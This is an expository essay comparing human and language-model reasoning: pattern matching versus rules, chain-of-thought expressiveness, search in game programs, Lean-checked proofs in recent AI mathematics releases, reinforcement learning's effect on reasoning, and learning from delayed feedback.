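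Choosing the 4 can also be a good habit in ordinary life. To find out whether a certain mushroom causes a rare rash, a doctor would ask people with the rash, who correspond to the 4, what they had eaten. Questioning the millions of people without the rash, who correspond to the 7, would be a very slow way to find out. The habit gives the wrong answer in the card task only because the question is about just those four cards.

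People don't always stop at habit. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, describes an analysis of 228 experiments that supports a theory with two processes. Intuition picks the cards that match the claim, such as A and 4, and deliberation looks for cards that could disprove it. The timing data of Lampinen and colleagues are consistent with this. Their participants had to choose exactly two cards, and overall they did no better than chance. But the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance when the rule was realistic. With arbitrary rules, even they were close to chance. (People who take longer may also be more careful in general, so the extra time may not be what helped.)

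### What a chess master remembers

A little familiarity helps ordinary people in the card task, and chess shows what many years of it can do. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, and asked each to rebuild them from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared.

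The master therefore didn't just have a better memory. Chase and Simon also timed the players, who put pieces down in quick bursts with pauses between them. The researchers took each burst to be a familiar group, such as a castled king behind its pawns, which the player could remember as one item. They suggested that familiar groups also bring plausible moves to mind, so that a master often sees a good move before calculating anything.

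The experiment had only three players, and it tested memory rather than the choice of moves. It is still good evidence that expertise in a game with completely explicit rules depends heavily on recognition, because the beginner knew how every piece moves just as well as the master did. Recognition doesn't replace calculation, however, since a master still has to work out whether the move that comes to mind wins. Minsky similarly saw pattern recognition as a way to shorten a search.

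### The same questions for people and models

Most tests of language models on altered problems have no human comparison group. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models the same kind of short questions about everyday events. Each person answered 55 of the 433 questions. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

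People got 71% right on average. Two frontier models did better: DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

In one question, some soup is on the stove, a person called Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to decide whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models get this right. If one word is changed so that the soup is on the table, it should get colder, but people and models often still answer "warmer". They do much better when the question is reversed and they have to work out where the soup must have been if it got colder.

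This was part of a wider pattern. People were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object's state and 79% of the time when it did not. For changes of position, the figures were 88% and 70%. People seem to expect an action in a story to have its usual effect, and they sometimes miss the detail that prevents it.

In a follow-up, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the object. When Ali turned on the stove with coffee on the table, 79% of answers were "colder". With stew on the table, fewer than 1% were. Studdiford and Lupyan treat the choice of object as irrelevant, which is debatable. Someone who turns on a stove near a pot of stew is probably about to heat it, and stories often leave out steps such as moving the pot. People seldom put coffee on the stove. So those who answered "warmer" may have sensibly guessed that Ali was heating the stew. This weakens the claim that they made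 a mistake, but it doesn't support the view that people use a rule that ignores content, because the guess depends on knowing about stew.

This defence is weaker for other questions. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali. People scored 58% on compass questions about nearby objects, only a little better than guessing, and 64% on those about distant places such as Chicago. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that Chicago makes people think of a map, while a painting makes them think of a room, where compass directions seldom matter. By that reasoning, questions about "in front of" and "behind" should be easier with paintings than with cities, but people scored 67% with nearby objects and 75% with distant ones. The wording affected people's answers, but this explanation doesn't fit all the results.

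To check whether people were just not paying attention, the researchers tested a second group (of 70 or 49 people; the paper gives both numbers) and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time raised the odds of a wrong answer the second time almost fourfold. Random slips would not repeat like this, though a consistent misreading of the question would. Participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

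Many of the questions that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, matched people most closely. Across 22 groups of questions, sorted by topic and direction, its preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy, though it scored only 61%. The frontier models resembled people less, because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer chains of thought on the questions that people found hardest.

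### Switching off parts of a model

Similar errors don't prove that two systems work the same way, so Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, the transformer components that pass information between the words of a text.

They wrote six variants of each question. Three changed something that affected the answer, such as replacing "north of" with "south of", and three changed something that shouldn't, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They recorded a head's activity while the model read a variant, inserted it while the model read the original question, and measured how far the answer moved. They called a head content-sensitive if it moved the answer more when the object changed, and abstraction-sensitive if it moved the answer more when the relation changed.

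The researchers then switched off heads by setting their output to zero. Switching off even a few of the most content-sensitive heads made Gemma's answers noticeably less like people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads had a smaller effect, smaller even than switching off randomly chosen heads. The pattern was similar across the 15 models analysed this way. The activity of the content-sensitive heads also predicted which questions people would get wrong better than the activity of the abstraction-sensitive heads did.

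The models did contain heads that responded to abstract relations, so the experiment doesn't show that they lacked abstract knowledge. The larger effect of the content-sensitive heads also has another possible explanation. These heads tended to be in earlier layers, and switching them off reduced the models' accuracy more. Damage early in a network can disturb everything after it, so some of the lost similarity may reflect a model that was working badly. The comparison with random heads helps, but it doesn't fully solve this problem unless the random heads came from equally early layers.

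The researchers took all of these measurements inside language models, and for people they measured only answers and response times. They infer that people also match patterns because people make similar errors, and the similarity depends on content-sensitive parts of the models. That inference is plausible but indirect, since models learn from text that people wrote and could copy people's errors without sharing the process that produced them. Lampinen and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results. They also suggest that people and models may both rely on content because it usually leads to the right answer. Similar mistakes would follow from either explanation, so we can't tell from the mistakes alone which is correct.

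### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found that people and models made opposite mistakes. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the obvious answer became correct. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night, and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the obvious answer, that he left the next day, is correct.

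Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. A hundred adults answered six questions each, on paper. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

The scoring accepted any answer that made logical sense, including a horse called Sunday that leaves on a Monday. When the researchers accepted only the intended answer, both scores fell, but people still did better without the trick (77.4%) than with it (36.7%).

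Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 91% involved a trick interpretation. People adapted more, giving trick interpretations for 63% of the real riddles and 12% of the altered ones, compared with 83% and 50% for the models.

Memory explains much of the models' behaviour. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But Gemini looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered riddles, so a model can remember a riddle and still notice that the question has changed.

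The comparison with people has two weaknesses. Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without extended chains of thought and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, whereas people had no time limit. They also excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, although the models had clearly memorized many of the riddles. On the real riddles, people therefore had to work out answers that a model could often recall.

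### How both studies can be right

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models reason in much the same way, but Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people are more flexible than models. Their results are compatible because the studies used material familiar to different groups.

People know what usually happens when somebody turns on a stove, and language models were trained on many descriptions of it. Both therefore expect the soup to get warmer and can miss the word "table". Only the models had a strong expectation about the riddles. A model that has seen the cowboy riddle hundreds of times is primed to answer with the horse's name, while a person who has never heard it just reads that the cowboy arrived on Sunday and left on Monday. In both studies, the typical mistake was to give the answer to the familiar version of a question after a detail had changed.

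If this is right, people who know a riddle by heart should make the models' mistake more often. Fascendini and colleagues can't test this, because they excluded those people's answers. Researchers could teach people the riddles and give them the altered versions a few weeks later. If people answered correctly, that would be much stronger evidence that they check what a question requires in a way that most of these models did not.

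The studies also measured different kinds of similarity between people and models. Studdiford and Lupyan mainly asked whether the same questions were hard for both, while Fascendini and colleagues asked whether both switched strategies when the problem changed. The same everyday questions can be hard for both even if they differ in how readily they drop a strategy that doesn't apply.

### Formal reasoning as something people learn

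If people rely so much on familiar content, how can they do logic and mathematics at all? The psychologist James McClelland, who helped develop neural networks as models of the mind, offered an answer in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022). He starts from the premise that formal systems of thought are cultural inventions. People can use them only after long immersion in an education that teaches and encourages them. A network would need similar experience to learn the same skills.

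McClelland also thinks that formal reasoning involves more than moving symbols around according to rules. One of his examples is a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, which concerns a right-angled triangle with short sides a and b and long side c. Draw a square with sides of length a + b and put four copies of the triangle inside it. If the triangles form two rectangles in opposite corners, the space left over consists of two squares, with areas a² and b². If you slide one triangle into each corner, the space left over is a single tilted square with area c². Moving the triangles doesn't change how much space they cover, so

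a² + b² = c²

The conclusion holds for every right-angled triangle, but a reader reaches it partly by picturing shapes that move. The reader still has to learn that this counts as a proof and that the particular triangle in the drawing doesn't matter.

McClelland's other example is a puzzle in which the solver puts two crosses in every row, column and marked region of a grid, with no two crosses touching. In a region of three cells in a line, the crosses have to go at the two ends. People soon notice this and can explain why. They may then find the more general rule that if all of a region's cells are in one column, the rest of that column must be empty. They can turn this into a subgoal, such as first marking every cell that can't hold a cross, and teach the method to someone else.

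In 2022 McClelland thought that networks lacked this kind of deliberate work towards a goal and might need designs beyond the transformer to achieve it. Language models have since made a lot of progress. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's notes on unfamiliar games contained rules and plans of this sort.

The results of the card task fit McClelland's view quite well. Mathematicians fail an abstract version half the time, which would be odd if logic were how the mind works. If logic is a tool, people may know how to use it and still not do so, especially when the question doesn't look like a logic exercise. But this can't fully explain rule-like thought, because anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", without needing school to learn it. McClelland's view applies best to explicit logic and mathematics, and he assumes the cultural origin of these systems rather than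 testing it.

### Knowing a rule and using it

Defenders of human rationality can reply that people are able to notice a mistake and correct it. Someone who says the painting is now south of Ali will probably withdraw the answer after drawing a small map. Studdiford and Lupyan agree, and they say their results don't show that people lack abstract models of cause and effect.

This reply depends on the distinction between competence, which is what a person's knowledge makes possible, and performance, which is what the person does on a particular occasion. A tired accountant who adds a column wrongly still knows how to add. Studdiford and Lupyan describe an earlier finding that people can state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones but often mistake 798 for an odd number. Their quick judgements are affected by what the number looks like, even though they know a rule that covers every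 whole number.

The distinction between competence and slips can be used to explain away any error if every success counts as competence and every failure as a slip. If people give the right answer after more time, a hint or a drawing, they probably had the knowledge all along, but the case for hidden competence is weaker if they keep making the same mistake and defend it. Wason's students defended their choice of cards even with the disproof in front of them, so some people don't reconsider when they have every reason to. However, similar people can solve the problem about underage drinkers, which requires the same choice of cards.

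People seem able to reason by rules, but they do it less often and less reliably than we usually assume when contrasting them with machines. They are more likely to do it when they have been taught how, have time, and notice that their first answer might be wrong.

The same allowance applies to models. The riddle experiment measured how they perform when they have to answer almost immediately, and a person answering that quickly might also do worse. When Lampinen and colleagues let strong models from 2024 and earlier write out their reasoning on the card task, the models sometimes did much better with arbitrary and nonsense rules. They improved most when the prompt included worked examples of the right kind of reasoning.

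## What do written steps, search and proof checking add?

A language model can often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, even if it fails when it has to answer at once. Part of the reason is mathematical, since one pass through a network can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on each other, whatever the network has learned.

### The limits of a single pass

Suppose a ball lies under the first of five cups, in places numbered 1 to 5, and someone swaps the cups in two places at a time: 1 and 2, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, then 5 and 1. The ball moves to place 2, then to place 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends at place 1. Each move depends on where the previous swap left the ball, so the obvious method takes as many dependent steps as there are swaps.

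A transformer chooses each token in a single pass through its layers. Each layer processes all the words in parallel, and the network can build on a result only in a later layer. A network with 60 layers therefore has 60 rounds of computation, whether a problem involves four swaps or four thousand.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how far written steps lift this limit. They start from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if the circuits can grow wider and a gate can test whether most of its inputs are on. TC⁰ includes multiplying and sorting numbers, but almost certainly not the cup game. If it included the cup game, it would equal a class called NC¹, and most computer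 scientists believe the two differ. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

If the model writes down the ball's place after every swap (2, 5, 5, 1), the text stores each result for the next pass. To produce each new number, the model needs only the last number it wrote and the next swap in the list, and it can look up both in one pass.

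How much this helps depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory: enough to keep track of a few places in the input |
| About n | Every task for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the cup game |
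| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also at most a fixed power of n |

For a text of a million words, log n is only about 20, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which so few steps would help. With about n² steps, a transformer can work out whether a map's one-way streets lead from one place to another. This task is also thought to be impossible in a single pass.

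These results follow from a general one. Let CoT(t) be the problems that a transformer can solve by writing t tokens. Then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

The left side means that a transformer that writes t tokens can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the transformer writes down only the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To read a tape cell, the transformer looks back for the last entry that changed it. The right side means that an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer with little more memory than the t tokens take up.

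The proofs of what transformers can do assume a slightly modified design and an idealised form of attention. The limits concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't explain every failure on a short problem. In the cup game, a network could first combine neighbouring pairs of swaps, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which reduces 64 swaps to one in six rounds. At three layers a round, 60 layers would in principle be enough for about a million swaps, so a model of that depth that loses the ball after 50 swaps has hit some other limit.

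The other limit is often learning. A proof that some setting of the weights can solve a problem with written steps doesn't show that training will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that they studied what transformers can express, not what they can learn. The gap between the two can be wide, as when reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi even with the full procedure in the prompt.

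### Go with and without search

A model can use written steps to carry out a procedure it knows. When it doesn't know which step to take, it may have to search. Researchers can measure what search adds unusually cleanly in game programs, because they can switch search off without changing the network.

AlphaGo Zero, built by Google DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. During training, the program explored 1,600 lines of play before each move. Each line followed moves that the network gave a high probability or that the program had explored little, until it reached a new position. The network then estimated the chance of winning from there, and the program used that estimate to update the value of every move along the line. After this search, it tended to play the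 move it had explored most.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also let the network play by itself, by choosing whichever move it rated highest. They reported these ratings:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
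| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The network alone, without looking ahead, would therefore win about 37% of its games against the program that had used search to beat a professional 5–0. It would win roughly one game in 200,000 against its own full version.

Recognition alone was enough for very strong Go, as one might expect from Chase and Simon's study of chess masters, but search added 2,130 rating points. The network's own strength also came from search. After each training game, the program adjusted the network to predict the winner and the moves that the search had favored. A better network then made the next search better. The ratings measure what search adds to a network already trained on the results of millions of earlier searches, so they don't show how well a network could have learned without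 any.

### Chess without search

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search, to evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million games people had played online, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting evaluations, about 15 billion in all. To play, the transformer evaluated each legal move once and chose the best.

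In fast online games against people, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299, about 400 points below Stockfish running with the same short time limit used to generate the training data. The transformer's input did not include earlier positions, so it had no way to avoid a draw by repetition. It also tended to delay finishing games it was winning easily, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the winning moves in those games.

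The experiment shows that strong chess doesn't require search at the moment of play. Memorised positions can't explain the result, because chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. But a searching program supplied all the training evaluations. The transformer learned to recognise what a search would find, though the remaining gap suggests that it didn't learn all of it.

These experiments count against a strict division in which recognition handles perception and search handles thought. Search can discover solutions that recognition later produces instantly, much as a chess player who once had to calculate a standard checkmate eventually just sees it. Search is most useful in positions where no such shortcut exists or nobody has learned it yet.

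### A network that proposes proofs

Search has a further advantage in mathematics because a computer can check a finished proof with certainty. Lean, a programming language for this purpose, keeps a list of what remains to be proved and accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it.

Suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to some number plus itself. A network might propose writing the numbers as a + a and b + b. The proof checker Lean accepts this, and the next step is to find a number c such that a + a + b + b = c + c. If the network proposes c = a + b, simple algebra finishes the proof. If it proposes c = a × b, Lean accepts the step, but the remaining goal is to prove that a + a + b + b = ab + ab, which is generally false. The search then has to go back and try something else. So a checker prevents false conclusions, but the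 network can still propose steps that lead to dead ends, and the checker doesn't suggest better ones.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, combined this with the method of AlphaGo Zero. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. A bad translation did little harm, since it was still something to prove or disprove.
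2. A network proposed steps and estimated how much of a proof was left, and a tree search explored the most promising ones.
3. Lean rejected every invalid step.
4. When the search found a complete proof or disproof, the network learned from it.
5. For the hardest problems, the system generated many variants of the problem and trained on those before it tried the original again.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. That was a silver-medal score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on a problem, while the students had nine hours for all six.

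A year later, an experimental language model from OpenAI solved five of the six new problems within the students' time limits. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language without Lean or any other tool, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, and three former medallists graded them. Finding proofs at this level therefore did not require a formal checker. A checker was still useful for verifying them, because somebody has to read a proof in ordinary language. In early 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

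In AlphaProof, Lean guided the search one step at a time, whereas OpenAI's later systems applied the checker to completed arguments. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing open problems. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total at an earlier model's prices. People wrote up the arguments with the help of the same model, which then translated them into formal proofs to be checked in Lean.

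### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to Scientific American's reporting in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. By contrast, a large swarm of agents had worked on the solution OpenAI announced a month earlier to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the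 solution took 88 hours, and that translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had long known that the relevant zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all on the line at 1/2. The claimed proof rules out zeros above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. Earlier proofs ruled out only a narrowing region at each edge of the strip.

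Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. About 42% of the main results, including the zeta result, come with a complete Lean proof. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake about what it proves.

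Other results have less support. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. OpenAI also repaired 14 more. Errors can spread because the manuscripts build on each other. For example, a claimed proof that no algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed.

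Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority, because some may contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how the roughly 9% of problems that produced results differ from the rest. The papers are also slow to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

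#### What a Lean proof leaves open

Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done so for the release. A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument is right.

A model asked to translate a false proof into Lean can return a different, valid proof, so Lean's acceptance is not evidence that the original argument was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school exercise that asks for a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned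 a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in OpenAI's paper uses four extra derivatives to control a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two proofs. So the theorem may well be proven even though the written proof that people are trying to learn from has not been verified.

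At the end of October, OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147 pages private while five physicists decide what to do with them. The claim can't yet count as evidence about what the models can do.

Even allowing for many errors, the release shows that a system trained on examples can prove statements that nobody had proved before. Lean has confirmed many of the proofs. They can't be copies of proofs in the training data, but they could be new combinations of known methods. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Much human mathematics also combines known methods.

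### Does reinforcement learning create new reasoning?

Developers have trained recent reasoning models on problems whose final answers a program can check. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and training makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely. This training might give the model a new ability, or only bring out what it had already learned from text.

Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tried to find out by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success is

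1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Imagine a test with two problems. A base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one try per problem, training raises the average score from 16% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still score 50% because it never solves the second.

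Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, across several families of models. The trained models did better with one try or a few, but the base models overtook them with many tries. The base models could already produce the chains of thought that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, could go beyond that limit.

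Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Answers in one popular competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading some of the chains of thought for hard problems, and they found valid ones. They also got similar results for programs, which are much harder to guess. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a success only when both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model kept its lead on some tests even with many tries.

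Others replied that the training had been too short or badly arranged. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. On some logic puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many times it tried. On some mathematics tests, however, they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion about curriculum training, which puts easier problems before harder ones.

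There is no sharp line between training that adds an ability and training that selects one the model already has, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Given unlimited tries, any base model would eventually write any proof. If it had a one in two chance of choosing each right token in a 1,000-token proof, it would need about 10³⁰¹ tries on average. Training that made such a proof likely would technically only select something the model could already produce, but nobody would describe it that way. AlphaGo Zero, an extreme example, began with random moves that could by chance have produced a brilliant game, and reinforcement learning took it beyond every human player.

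Training of this kind seems able to reinforce only what the model actually produces. A solution that turns up once in a million tries will almost never earn a reward if the model gets only 64. The model can still reach such solutions in stages, when success on easier problems makes harder ones reachable. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, and a curriculum might help for the same reason. The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore good evidence about the training methods of early 2025, but weaker evidence for a permanent limit.

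Their findings are also weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than they may seem. Someone who asks a model for help usually gets one answer and can't tell whether it is right. For that person, raising the success rate from 30% to 90% is a large gain, even if training only selects among answers the model could already produce. A proof checker makes the 256 tries useful, because Lean can pick out the one that works. A model that has narrowed its range of attempts may then be the worse choice.

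### Is such a system still pattern recognition?

Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), the published version of their Turing lecture, they listed deficiencies that they thought scaling alone could not overcome. Networks needed too many examples, performed badly when the training distribution changed, and did best at what psychologists call system 1 tasks, which feel effortless, such as recognising an object. Work on system 2 tasks, which take a deliberate sequence of steps, was "still in its infancy".

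They suggested that fast, intuitive networks could guide a slower search, as in AlphaGo. They shared the aims of older symbolic research, including abstract variables and knowledge in pieces that a system can recombine, but they wanted neural networks to achieve these aims with vectors and learned weights rather than relying on a separate symbolic program.

Events since then have partly supported them. As well as increasing scale, developers added long chains of thought and reinforcement learning. But most of this work used the existing transformer and didn't need the new kinds of network that the lecture discussed.

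Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that a language model produces plausible guesses and that only an external checker can turn them into sound plans. When a program checked GPT-4's plans for rearranging blocks and sent back the errors it found up to 15 times, the success rate rose from about a third to 82%. On this view, the model and the checker reason only as a combined system, to which the model contributes a kind of approximate recall.

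The evidence for that description has since weakened. Later in 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote a long chain of thought, solved 98% of the block problems without a checker. When they replaced the action names with misleading words, it still solved 53%, while earlier models had solved almost none. The drop shows that familiar wording mattered a lot, but recall can't easily explain the problems it still solved. By October 2026, a model could write research-level proofs from one prompt and use Lean only afterwards.

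In systems that propose and check solutions, most of the credit arguably belongs to the learned networks that make the proposals. Minsky pointed out that a machine that can check solutions still can't try every candidate, and these networks have improved enormously, while the checker is an ordinary program that has hardly changed. But the checker is still necessary, because a network that is right one time in a hundred is very valuable if you can identify the correct attempt and nearly useless otherwise.

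Whether all this is still pattern recognition depends on whether the term refers to a single pass through the network or the whole process. A single pass fits the definition reasonably well, though networks can also learn exact rules, as the one that did addition on a clock face showed. The whole process fits badly, because a system that writes down a result, builds on it, abandons a line that fails and tries another is carrying out a search. This is true even if a trained network chooses every step, just as describing a chess program as switching is misleading even though each part of the computer only switches a current on or off.

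Critics were right that one act of recognition has limits, and the results on single passes make some of those limits precise. But the network can supply much of what is missing by writing out chains of thought, at least in fields where training could rely on a quick and dependable check. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one in an instant, and Lean can test a long proof in far less time than a person would need to read it. Nobody can check a business strategy or a new treatment for a slowly progressing disease that way, because the result may not be known for years.

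## Why is distant feedback hard to learn from, and how much does it cost?

Distant feedback can mean at least four things, and some of them do much more harm than others.

- **Late feedback with a label.** A laboratory returns a blood test after a week, with the patient's name on it. The doctor knows which decision the result concerns, but has had to make other decisions in the meantime.
- **Feedback after many other actions.** A chess player makes forty moves and then loses. The result doesn't show which moves were to blame.
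- **Sparse reward.** A combination lock opens for one number and does nothing for all the others. The feedback is immediate, but nearly all of it is the same.
- **Late observation.** Someone on Earth who steers a rover on the Moon sees where it was more than a second ago.

In real tasks, success is often both rare and hard to trace to particular actions. A beginner who plays chess only against a master almost never wins, and even a lucky win would not show which moves led to it.

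### Late answers to separate questions

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, calculated how much delay harms learning when each piece of feedback is labelled with the choice it belongs to. Their simplest case is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which gives a random reward with a fixed average unknown to the learner. The learner's regret is the reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time.

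Suppose a website has two advertisements, which 5% and 3% of visitors click, and each result arrives 100 visitors late. One of the methods that Joulani and colleagues propose puts the results for each advertisement in a separate queue. An ordinary learning program, designed for prompt feedback, takes its results from these queues. If the queue for the advertisement it wants to try is empty, the website keeps showing that advertisement until a result comes in. Because the averages don't change, an old result is as informative as a new one. The only loss comes from extra showings of the worse advertisement, and there can be at most 100 of those, so the delay costs no more than

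100 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 2 clicks

on average, whether the campaign reaches ten thousand visitors or ten million.

The guarantee is weaker if the averages can change, or if an opponent chooses the rewards to make the learner do badly, because a late result may then describe a situation that has passed. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run a separate copy of the learning program for every outstanding result, so each copy learns from only a fraction of the data. If regret normally grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a delay of 99 rounds multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret by ten. They had a proof that so large an increase is unavoidable for learners that also find out what rewards the other options would have given, but they could not show this in general.

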